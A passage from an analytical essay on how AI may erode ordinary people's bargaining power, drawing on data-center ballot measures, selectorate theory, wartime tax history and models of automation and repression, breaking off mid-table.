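
### Work that people have already given

The millions of people whose writing trained AI models have an argument for a share of the profits, but little bargaining power over models that already exist.

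Suppose a developer could make 100 from a model trained on certain people's writing, and nothing without that writing. Before training, the writers could refuse as a group and bargain for 50. After training, the developer earns the 100 whether or not they cooperate. The writers have become null players, even though the model would not exist without them.

Writers can still withhold new work. If new writing would raise an AI developer's income from 100 to 110, the writers can bargain over the extra 10 and might get 5. They would get less if the developer could buy similar material from someone else or produce it with AI. They would also have to refuse together, since one missing writer among millions would hardly affect the model.

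Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, examine proposals to pay people a share of the profits from AI trained on their data. They distinguish backward-looking dividends, which reward data people have already provided, from forward-looking ones, which pay for new data. Online markets that pay workers for each contribution can't reward past data, and companies have no commercial reason to pay for it, so a backward-looking dividend would have to come from a law or from generosity.

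Vincent and colleagues also simulated payments based on how much each piece of data improved a model, which they measured by estimating how the model would perform without it. In some simulations, the dividends were much more unequal than incomes in the United States.

This method has another weakness when people provide the same information. Suppose two people have each written down the same fact, which is worth 100 to a developer. The developer could do without either text, so each writer would receive nothing, although the developer would lose 100 if it had neither. Before training, the Shapley value would have given each writer 16.7 and the developer 66.7. The core would have given the developer everything, because the writers would have undercut each other.

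A court could restore the writers' leverage by letting them stop the use of a model already trained on their work. They would be veto players again, but their power would come from the court and last only as long as the developer had to obey the court's order.

### Who can still say no?

AI developers also have to keep obtaining inputs such as chips, electricity and sites for data centers. The people who control these inputs can refuse to supply them.

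Suppose an AI company, a chip supplier and a town can produce 100 together, and nothing if any one of them refuses. All three are veto players, and the Shapley value gives each of them 33.3. If a second town is equally suitable, neither town is a veto player. Each town's Shapley value is then 8.3, while the company and the chip supplier get 41.7 each. With ten suitable towns, each town's value is 0.15.

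In the core, two or more towns get nothing, because the company can always turn to the one that asks for less. In practice, a town would want at least enough to cover the noise, the strain on its water supply and other costs. If those costs come to 5, competition between towns pushes the payment down toward 5.

The same calculation applies to chip suppliers. A company that can buy suitable chips from only one supplier may have to give that supplier a large part of its profit, but a second, equally good supplier would remove most of the first one's bargaining power.

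Each town's refusal also strengthens the towns that haven't refused. If eight of the ten suitable towns ban data centers, the Shapley value of each remaining town rises from 0.15 to 8.3. If nine ban them, the last town becomes a veto player.

### The votes of November 2026

Many American towns have begun to refuse data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that voters took the more restrictive side in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

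Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Five Ohio communities, including Urbana and Piqua, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community required voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. That rule may be better for bargaining than a ban, because it lets residents see an offer before deciding whether to accept it.

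In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 such measures planned or already decided in 2026. Nine were only advisory and carried no legal veto. Citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 on the ballot, so most of the pressure came from residents rather than local officials.

Courts can also take the decision away from voters. Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, planned a referendum on a 2,614-acre zone for data centers, but the state's Supreme Court blocked the vote, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments.

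A state can strengthen its towns by stopping them from competing with each other. New York's governor did this in July 2026 by pausing data center permits statewide, the first such pause in the country. But developers can still go to another state, and states compete for them too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order*, ten states each lose more than $100 million a year in revenue to data center tax exemptions.

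### What have communities received?

Developers have responded to the opposition with money and gifts. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, describes several examples:

- In Saline, Michigan, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a better recreation center, with a waterfall and a lazy river. The data center nearby costs $43 billion, more than 4,000 times as much.
- Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas.
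- Teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, got $50,000 bonuses from Meta.
- NorthPoint Development proposed paying $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it could build a data center there for Amazon. Some residents called this a bribe.

Ledonne's *Second hyper-scale data center moves forward in De Soto* (2026) reported that residents of De Soto, Kansas, were already petitioning for a ban in late September 2026. In mid-October the data center developer, Digital Realty, offered every household $1,000 a year in tax and utility credits for ten years. The company said it had a responsibility to strengthen communities, but CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* presented the offer as an attempt to win public support. The timing fits that explanation, though it doesn't prove that the petition caused the offer.

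The credits would cost $20 million, or about 0.3% of the $7.5 billion project. Under the proposed deal, Digital Realty would get back 80% of the new property tax from its development to cover eligible project costs. The city expected about $12 million a year from electricity fees and sales taxes, six times the yearly value of the household credits. In November the council postponed its decision to study the agreement and the tax incentives, according to The Mirror's *De Soto city council postpones step toward $7.5 billion data center campus* (2026).

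Tax terms can matter far more than the gifts. The Federation of American Scientists obtained and compared ten agreements between local governments and developers, including these six:

| Place | What the developer pays | Property tax terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million into a community fund | Rebate of 70% for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years and $5 million for a fire station, if it gets the tax break | No tax on equipment for five years, then large reductions for 20 more |
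| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million, mostly for emergency services and the sheriff | Pays most local bodies 25% of the usual tax on equipment for at least 15 years |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects | No tax break in the agreement |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million for a foundation and a clean energy fund | No tax break in the agreement |
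| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | Developer will not seek a tax break |

Cedar Rapids is giving back $529 million in tax to a developer that is putting $18 million into the community fund, or about $29 for every $1. Whether this is a good deal for the city depends on whether the developer would have come without the rebate. The city expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax, so it could keep more than $400 million after the rebate. If the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the city is better off by most of that amount. If the developer would have come anyway, the city has given up far more in tax than the fund receives.

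Tax terms can be worth far more than a community payment. St. Louis expects $432 million in revenue over ten years, about 27 times its community payment. It got that payment without offering a tax break, which suggests that some towns could ask for more than they do. But the cities differ in their land, power supplies and taxes, and ten agreements are too few to show which bargaining methods work best.

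The agreements also don't show what voters' resistance is worth. Frederick County got the largest payment in the table even though the court had blocked its referendum. The county still controlled the zoning rules, and the developer paid partly for the county's promise to freeze them during construction.

Residents often have little say in these negotiations. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) explains that officials and developers often negotiate in private under confidentiality agreements. Officials may also want something different from what residents want, such as revenue for the city budget instead of lower household bills. A town's bargaining power therefore may not benefit everyone who lives there, and it doesn't help people in places where no one wants to build.

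### Consent can be used up too

A town's power to refuse is greatest before construction begins. Once the data center is running, the town's position is closer to that of writers whose work has already trained a model. It may still be able to change taxes, water prices or noise limits, but developers try to prevent this in advance. In DeKalb, Illinois, rules that the city adopts after approving the project don't apply to the developer unless the developer accepts them.

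A contract's details then determine how much of the original bargain is kept. Lancaster's developers had to back their $20 million with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if they don't. The agreement in Pima County, Arizona, names sums for various purposes but leaves the payments to the developer's discretion. The county's residents would be relying on the developer's generosity after giving up the consent that might have secured a firm promise.

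## How many people does a government still need?

People who add nothing to production can still have leverage over a government that needs their votes, taxes or obedience. How well it treats them may depend on how many of them it needs.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out *selectorate theory*. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the party members in a one-party state. The *winning coalition* is the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. A ruler can keep their support with private goods, such as cash, monopolies and rigged contracts, which go only to supporters, or with public goods, such as honest courts and national defense, which benefit everyone.

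Suppose a ruler has 1 million a year and can either spend it all on flood defenses, worth 5 to each of the country's two million people, or divide it among the supporters they need. If the ruler needs 500,000 supporters, each would get only 2 in cash, so the ruler prefers the flood defenses. If the ruler needs 100 supporters, each would get 10,000, so the ruler prefers to hand out cash, and the country goes without defenses worth 10 million. The two options are worth the same to supporters when there are 200,000 of them, because each would then get 5 in cash.

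People outside the coalition also gain when it is large, because the ruler can't protect supporters from a flood without protecting their neighbors. They lose the flood defenses as soon as the ruler needs fewer than 200,000 supporters, long before that number approaches zero.

Supporters can demand less when the selectorate is larger, because they are easier to replace, much like towns competing for a data center. A rival who wants to take over has to lure some of them away, but they can't be sure the rival will keep them on afterwards. If the ruler needs 100 supporters and the selectorate has 1,000 members, a defector has about a one in ten chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. Suppose the rival offers defectors 10,000 each for the first year, and people value next year's money at 90% of this year's. In a simplified version of the model, the ruler can then keep all 100 loyal for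 about 1,100 each and have 890,000 left. With a selectorate of only 200, loyalty would cost about 1,800 each.

### Testing the theory

In their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, the same four political scientists compared many countries and estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest.

In their paper *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found a serious flaw in the book's statistics. Countries with large coalitions are usually democracies, so a fair test has to separate the effects of the two. The book's tests adjusted only for the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size could not predict, so they attributed any effect the two shared to coalition size alone. Clarke and Stone corrected this and recalculated 70 results. In 33 of them, the effect of coalition size either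 lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. Its estimate for life expectancy had been more than four times too large, and after the correction, larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending instead of higher.

The theory's inventors accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) reported new tests without the flawed adjustment and found the predicted effect for 28 of 31 public and private goods. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a better measure, built from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. The new measure generally predicted 30 kinds of government policy better than eight standard indicators of regime type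 did, even among democracies alone or non-democracies alone.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the theory's two groups mean much in dictatorships that have no real rules for replacing a leader. Comparisons between countries also can't show what would happen if a country kept its elections but its government stopped needing workers, taxpayers and soldiers, because every government in these data needed all three.

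### Money, officials and force

Governments depend on their people for more than votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people fairly well largely because they can't function unless those people pay taxes, run the administration, keep order and fight. States also rely on most people complying willingly, since forcing everyone would be far too expensive. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the paper credits this dependence with much of the growth of public education and political rights.

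A government's need for tax revenue can give it a reason to build schools. Suppose a school costs 5 a year and raises its former pupils' wages by 40. A government that taxes wages at 25% collects an extra 10, so it gains 5 by building the school, even if it doesn't care about the pupils. If AI does most of the work and schooling raises wages by only 8, the government collects an extra 2 and loses 3. It would then build the school only for some other reason, such as winning the parents' votes.

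### Conscription and taxes on the rich

War once made governments need almost everybody. Before 1914, no country with an income tax charged its highest earners more than 10%, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve said in an interview, Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. The First World War changed that. Michigan Radio quotes these top rates of income tax from a 2010 paper by Scheve and David Stasavage:

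| | Earlier top rate | Later top rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% when the war began | 77% by its end |
| Canada | 21.9% in 1917 | 72.5% by 1920 |
| France | 2% in 1915 | 50% in 1919 |

In that paper, *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass armies led people to demand that the rich bear their share of the war's burden. Their slides *Taxing the Rich* (2015), which cover 20 countries over two centuries, report that mobilizing a mass army raised the top tax rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote had no clear positive effect. They had found the same pattern for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012).

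Canada's government initially fought the First World War with volunteers and paid for it with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt. In April 1917 the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, and unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth." In July the government introduced an income tax bill. In that autumn's election, both main platforms addressed the demand.

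Scheve and Stasavage argue that wartime governments' need for money doesn't fully explain these taxes, because the countries in the deepest financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. In Britain, taxes also rose much more steeply on high incomes. The rate on an income of £100 rose from 5.4% in 1913 to 9.9% in 1918, while the rate on an income of £10,000 rose from 8% to 42.5%.

Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, looked for the same effect within one country, where every district shared the same national debt. He matched the home addresses of about 840,000 British war dead to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point in the death rate among local conscripts, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. MPs from the hardest-hit constituencies were also more likely to vote for progressive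 taxes, and the link was strongest among Conservatives. He accepts that the debt probably mattered too.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that people wanted higher taxes on the rich as compensation for an unequal sacrifice in war. This fits the timing better than a bargain in which soldiers fought in return for those taxes, because governments also raised top tax rates just after the wars, when they no longer needed the soldiers. Conscripts were also in a weak position to bargain, since they could not lawfully refuse to fight. In democracies, people could vote for this compensation, which may be why democracies raised top rates more than other countries that mobilized.

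*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Smaller wars did not have the same effect. About 2.7 million Americans fought in Vietnam without a comparable rise in top tax rates, and Scheve and Stasavage limit their argument to wars that require a substantial part of the population to fight. Scheve expects future wars to use drones and professional soldiers. The public would then lose both the leverage of being needed to fight and the claim to compensation for fighting.

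### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers can bring down a government by refusing to fire on civilians. On Sunday, August 4, 2024, clashes between protesters and supporters of the Bangladeshi government killed at least 91 people, and the government imposed a nationwide curfew. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports that the army chief met his generals online that night, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. The army chief told Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's office. On Monday, tens of thousands of people marched into the capital, and Hasina fled to India after 15 years in power.

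The army chief was related to Hasina by marriage, so she had not simply picked the wrong general. A retired brigadier told Reuters that the troops were uneasy about what they saw in the streets. The Week's *Revealed* (2026) reports that officers at a meeting on August 3 had also argued that their weapons were too lethal to use on civilians. One bullet from an armored vehicle's gun could kill five to seven people.

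Some of the security forces did not refuse. The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, cites a Human Rights Watch report that police shot dead people who were trying to put out a fire. But the government fell because the one force strong enough to hold back the crowds refused.

When soldiers refuse to shoot protesters, power may pass to the army rather than the public. In October 2025, an army unit in Madagascar called CAPSAT urged the security forces to refuse orders to fire on protesters, and the president reportedly fled (DW, *Madagascar*, 2025). Soon afterwards, a CAPSAT colonel announced in a national broadcast that the army had taken power (Taha, *Madagascar protests*, 2025). CAPSAT handles personnel, logistics and technical services rather than front-line combat. A government with an automated army might still need people to do such support work.

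### Could AI remove these needs?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken each form of dependence, without any sudden takeover by machines:

- **Taxes.** As AI does more of the work, governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from people's earnings. They then have less reason to invest in people.
- **Force.** Automated police and armies can't sympathize with a crowd or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grow large enough to test anyone's loyalty.
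- **Law and administration.** Officials now interpret rules and can use their discretion. AI systems could draft, interpret and apply laws so complex that neither citizens nor politicians could follow them.

Elections might continue but have less and less influence on what the government does. Governments would have strong reasons to replace officials with AI, since it could be cheaper and a country that kept relying on people could fall behind its rivals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same pressure in armed forces, where commanders may come to see keeping human operators as irresponsible. It asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could leave any room for human disobedience.

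Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces labor would, they argue, remove the first reason and weaken the second. They compare a government living on AI revenue to one living on oil revenue, which can neglect its people's schooling without losing much income.

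They also draw on older military history. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who had bronze weapons dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and inequality fell as mass infantry replaced the elite. Iron weapons spread power because each one needed a person to carry it. Cheap drones that need no operators could be as common as iron weapons and still leave power with a few people.

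### Oil states that share

The comparison with oil is less gloomy than it may seem, because some oil states have shared their wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine themselves report these figures, and they cite research that attributes the sharing of wealth in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to fear of revolt. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, the *Position* (2026) paper that proposes taxing AI use, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That description is hard to reconcile with Oman's decline in child mortality, which was one of the fastest in the world.

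Norway is a stronger counterexample. It has saved its oil income in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, which had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

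That reply is weaker for the rich democracies, which already have courts, elections and working tax offices. More importantly, oil never replaced Norway's workers, police or soldiers. The government had a new source of money but still depended on its citizens for nearly everything else, so Norway's success doesn't show what a democracy would do once it could manage without them.

Another objection is that obedient AI could make elections more effective. If automated police and officials followed the law exactly, voters would no longer worry about generals or bureaucrats ignoring the result. This works only if the machines obey the law even when the people running the government don't. Machines that obey whoever is in charge would help a leader who lost an election and refused to leave office. Kulveit and colleagues also think making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions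 won't be enough, because the institutions using them could still drift away from what people want.

Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions change slowly, and that great wealth could keep people comfortable after they lost their power. They doubt this would last, because neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. In selectorate theory, wealth helps somewhat. Supporters who already have plenty of cash gain little from more, so they may prefer clean air or protection from epidemics, which would benefit other people too. They have no such reason to support public spending on schools and doctors, which they can buy privately for themselves.

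### What governments can automate in 2026

So far, AI has made governments better at watching, sorting and aiming than at doing without people.

| Need | What AI does | What still takes many people |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Picks out suspicious returns for audit | Earning and spending the money that governments tax |
| Administration | Drafts documents, answers routine questions, sorts applications | Teaching, nursing, inspecting buildings, settling disputed cases |
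| Policing | Matches faces and license plates, searches records | Patrolling streets, making arrests, enforcing a curfew |
| War | Analyzes intelligence, finds targets, helps guide drones | Holding ground, moving supplies, repairing equipment |

Taxes are the easiest of these needs to measure. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of OECD countries' revenue on average in 2022, according to Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*. Most of the rest came from taxes on people's wages and spending. Oil, by comparison, provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start looking more like those of oil producers. An AI boom could cause this shift while most people still had jobs, because profits could grow faster than wages.

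AI surveillance can reduce the number of willing police and soldiers a ruler depends on well before robots can patrol a street. The Bangladeshi generals had to choose whether to fire because a huge crowd was about to fill the capital. A government that used AI to find the organizers and arrest them early would still need some willing police, but it might never have to ask an army to fire on a crowd.

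Even a fully automated force would depend on some people, such as the engineers who maintain it, the officials who hold its access codes and the companies that supply its chips. They could refuse to cooperate, as CAPSAT's officers did. But a few hundred people are a small winning coalition, and selectorate theory predicts that a ruler would buy their loyalty with private rewards instead of public services.

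## Does the threat of revolt bring sharing or repression?

People whom a government no longer needs may still be able to overthrow it. That threat can lead those in power to share their wealth or to spend more on repression. Fear of revolution helped bring voting rights and social programs to much of Europe. A 2026 economic model predicts that owners in a highly automated economy would usually choose repression rather than sharing. The prediction depends on what repression costs and on whether people want more from a revolt as the owners grow richer.

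### Why elites gave away the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote because payments alone would not have persuaded people to call off a revolt. An elite that fears revolt this year may not fear it next year, and then it has no reason to keep paying. The vote lets people go on taxing the rich after the threat has passed.

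Suppose people earn 40 a year under a rich elite, and would get 60 a year either by revolution or by having the vote. They can threaten revolution only in some years, and in those years the elite can pay them up to 40 extra. If the threat arises one year in ten, the payments raise their average income to only 44. People who care about the long run will then revolt unless they get the vote. If it arises eight years in ten, the elite can pay 25 extra in each of those years, which brings the average to 60 and lets the elite keep its monopoly on power.

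Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that elites give the vote to groups that rarely pose a threat of revolt and money to groups that nearly always do. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, note that most other theories predict the opposite, with better-organized groups winning more power. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of Germany, where unions and socialists were a nearly constant threat. This made the German elite's promise to keep sharing income credible, so the elite had less need to share power than the elites of Britain and France.

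### Revolutions next door

The threat of revolution is hard to measure because a successful concession prevents the revolution. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) measured the threat using revolutions in other countries, since news of an uprising can encourage rebels and frighten rulers elsewhere. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main tests on the 16 major ones.

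In 12 Western European countries, each additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. The estimated long-run effect was about 30 points, because franchise extensions tend to last. Each additional event also raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75%.

Some rulers said openly that they were reforming to prevent revolution. After the French revolution of July 1830, Lord Grey told the British parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, the Danish king promised a wider franchise to a crowd outside his palace.

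Aidt and Jensen accounted for income, schooling, city growth and war. They calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. When they remove the effects of anything that affected all of Europe in a given year, the estimate is slightly smaller and, in one version, only marginally significant.

In their theory, fear of revolt leads rulers to extend the vote only if they would lose more from repression than from democracy. Where they would lose little by repressing, or a lot under democracy, the same news from abroad leads them to repress.

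### Norway's eight-hour day

Fear of revolt can also lead elites to adopt social policies without changing who can vote. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, studied the years after the Russian Revolution of 1917. In January 1919, Leon Trotsky invited revolutionary groups to help found the Comintern, the international organization of communist parties. Only radical groups were invited, so Rasmussen and Knutsen used the invitations to gauge how threatened each country's elite was likely to feel. Countries with invited groups cut working hours by more and had more generous social programs, even after allowing for economic growth, war and the strength of social democratic parties.

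*Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, by Rasmussen and Knutsen, describes how Norway's elites changed their minds about the eight-hour working day. Attempts to pass it failed in parliament in 1909 and 1915, but parliament adopted it in 1919, the year the Norwegian Labor Party joined the Comintern. The head of the main employers' federation explained that the federation had to give up "some of our old principles." Norway had stayed neutral in the First World War, so its reforms were not a reward for soldiers' sacrifices.

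The fear of revolt faded in 1923 and 1924. Rasmussen and Knutsen report that reforms already in force survived, but politicians dropped those they had only promised. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's point that people can't rely on promises made under a passing threat. It also suggests that an ordinary law can sometimes keep concessions in place after the threat passes, a role they assign to the vote.

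### Less power for restless peasants

Russia offers a more direct test of the claim that rare threats win more power than frequent ones. In 1864, Tsar Alexander II created elected local assemblies that could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law set the number of seats for peasants in each district, which averaged about 41% of the total. Dower and colleagues compared peasants' representation in 365 districts with the frequency of peasant unrest there between 1851 and 1863.

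Peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often. In a simple comparison, their share of seats was only about one percentage point lower in a fairly restless district than in a fairly quiet one. But the surviving records miss many disturbances, which can hide a real effect, so the researchers used the past extent of serfdom to predict unrest. They estimated that going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of unrest cut the peasants' share of seats from 48.3% to 38.5%. Predicting unrest from religious divisions gave similar results.

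The larger estimate assumes that serfdom affected the seats only through unrest, after accounting for factors such as soil, population and distance from Moscow. This assumption is debatable, because nobles who had recently owned many serfs may have had other reasons to keep the freed serfs out of power.

The allocation of seats fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, but the schools built afterwards do not. If frequent threats make promises of money believable, unrest should have helped peasants most in districts without assemblies. Dower and colleagues found instead that the link between unrest and new rural schools was more negative in those districts. They conclude that no existing model explains both results.

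Perhaps officials kept power and money away from peasants they feared. In Solikamsk, a restless district, the authorities gave landowning nobles more seats than there were eligible nobles.

### Elites with their own reasons

Elites may also extend the vote when they don't fear revolt. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of a divided elite can gain from letting more people vote, because it forces politicians to stop buying support with favors.

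As in selectorate theory, favors work less well when a politician needs more supporters. Suppose 100 rich men are the only voters, and each pays 1 in tax. A politician can win by dividing the 100 among 51 of them. Nobody knows who will be left out, so on average the rich men get back only the 1 they paid. If 1,000 people can vote, dividing the 100 among a majority gives each only about 0.2, so a politician does better by building sewers worth 1.5 to every voter. The rich gain from sharing the vote, provided that the new voters don't tax them heavily.

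This account would predict more reform as cities grew and needed more sewers and clean water. Aidt and Jensen allowed for city growth and still found an effect of revolutions abroad. They also considered whether these revolutions merely strengthened reformers within the elite, in which case peaceful reforms abroad should have strengthened them too. They found that peaceful reforms abroad had no such effect on the share of men with the vote, but did affect the timing of reforms. Allowing for peaceful reforms also made the estimated effect of revolutions on timing smaller.

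That test can't show which explanation is right, because Aidt and Jensen's own theory predicts that elites will treat a reform abroad as a warning of revolution. Both explanations can also be true, since fear of revolution may start a reform that part of the elite already wanted.

If elites shared power only out of fear, they would have less reason to share it once AI let them put down any revolt. If they shared it to restrain politicians who favored their rivals, competing AI owners might still want ordinary people to vote.

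### A model of automation and revolt

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) combines a model of revolt with a model of automation. Production consists of many tasks. Either a machine or a worker can do each one, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

In the simplest version, a unit of capital and a unit of labor are equally good at every task. A country with 10 units of labor and 5 of capital then produces 15, of which workers get 10 and owners get 5. If capital grows to 90, output rises to 100, but workers still get 10.

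The model then asks whether workers will revolt:

1. A revolt succeeds if a large enough fraction of the potential rebels join. Nobody knows exactly how large that fraction has to be.
2. A worker who joins gives up the wage, and gets a reward only if the revolt succeeds.
3. Each worker has a slightly different impression of how strong the government is, and uses it to guess what the others will do. A worker who is exactly undecided has no idea how many will join, and treats every turnout from 0 to 100% as equally likely.
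4. If the wage is a quarter of the reward, the undecided worker must see a 25% chance of success. Turnout has a 25% chance of exceeding 75%, so the revolt brings down any government that fewer than 75% of the potential rebels could topple. If every strength from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the government survives 25% of the time.

The government's chance of survival therefore equals the wage divided by the reward. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the reward is proportional to the owners' income per worker, since there is more to seize when owners are rich. The multiplier, β (beta), measures the incentive to revolt and is set to 4 in the table.

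| Capital | Share of tasks automated | Workers' income | Owners' income | Government's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 25% |
| 90 | 90% | 10 | 90 | 3% |

In this example, wages never fall, but the risk of revolt grows because the gap between owners' income and wages widens. Owners lose everything in a successful revolt, but no single firm has a reason to use fewer machines, because its own machines hardly change the risk.

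### Slow down, share or repress?

A government that served only the owners could manage this risk for them. In the model it has three tools.

The threat of revolt can slow automation. The owners' expected income is their income multiplied by the chance that they keep it. With a β of 4, that chance is the workers' income divided by four times the owners' income, so the owners' expected income is a quarter of the workers' income. A government that cared only about the owners and had no other tool would therefore make total wages as high as possible. Rulers have sometimes blocked machines for a similar reason. Elizabeth I rejected William Lee's knitting machine because she expected it to ruin her subjects by putting them out of work.

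It can also share, by taxing all incomes at the same rate and spending the money on public services that rebels would lose. The services are worth α (alpha) times what they cost. If α is 3, spending 1 on clinics or clean water is worth 3 to the workers.

Finally, it can repress. This costs a fixed fraction of output, R, and cuts the chance of a successful revolt to χ (chi).

The next table compares sharing with repression when α is 3, β is 4, R is 40% and χ is 5%. For simplicity, automation is the same under both policies. The last two columns give the owners' expected income as a percentage of national output.

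| Labor share | Best tax rate for owners | Chance of survival with sharing | Owners' income with sharing | Owners' income with repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37.5% | 94% | 23% | 0% |
| 30% | 44% | 54% | 21% | 28.5% |
| 0% | 50% | 37.5% | 19% | 57% |

When workers earn 60% of output, their wages do much to prevent revolt, and repression would use up the owners' entire 40%. As automation reduces wages, public services have to replace them, so the owners pay higher taxes. Even so, they become less safe because their growing income makes revolt more tempting. Repression still costs 40% of output, so it leaves them with more income as their share grows.

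The government also adjusts automation to suit its policy. If it shares, it allows less automation than the market would produce, but if it represses, it pushes automation past that level, even where replacing workers reduces output. It does this because the owners gain more from a lower labor share than they lose from the reduced output.

A country can therefore start by sharing and switch to repression once it has enough machines, even if its people have done nothing to provoke the change.

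### How expensive would repression have to be?

Once machines do everything, the best tax for the owners is 50%. With an α of 3, the government then survives with a probability of 1.5/β. Owners keep half the output when it survives, so they expect 0.75/β of output. With repression, they expect (1 − χ)(1 − R). Repression is better for them when

β > α / (4(1 − R)(1 − χ)).

If repression costs 80% of output (R = 80%) and χ is 5%, the threshold is 3 / (4 × 0.2 × 0.95), or about 3.9. If repression costs 40%, the threshold is about 1.3. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only cases in which sharing can't remove the danger completely, which in the long run means β is above α/2, or 1.5. In these cases, sharing lasts for values of β between 1.5 and 3.9 if repression costs 80% of output, but never lasts if it costs 40%.

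The two limits meet when repression costs about 47% of output, whatever the value of α. Below that cost, sharing can't last in any case the model covers. Most governments spend only a few percent of output on police and armed forces. Repression can have other costs, such as lost trade and skilled people leaving, but these would have to be very large to bring the total to 47%.

When the threat is weaker, owners do better by sharing. If β is 1, the same formulas imply that a tax of 33% would remove the danger and leave the owners with 67%, more than the 57% they could expect from repression at a cost of 40%. If β is 0.3, a tax of 10% is enough. The people's share rises with the threat until β is about 1.3 and the tax reaches 43%. Beyond that, owners prefer repression, and the people get almost nothing. A stronger threat can therefore leave people worse off, as it may have done in Russia's restless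 districts.

The government's threshold for choosing between sharing and repression also stays the same in a version of the model where firms can invent new tasks for people as well as automate old ones. Firms invent too few of these tasks from the owners' point of view, because each firm ignores how jobs reduce the risk of revolt.

### When owners turn against democracy

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a country that starts as a democracy. The workers are the majority and set the highest tax they can. The owners can either accept the tax or overthrow the government and pay for repression. In the long run, the owners prefer a coup if the tax rate is above 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R).

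| Cost of repression, as a share of output | Values of β above 1.5 for which sharing lasts | Tax above which owners prefer a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 to 3.9 | 81% |
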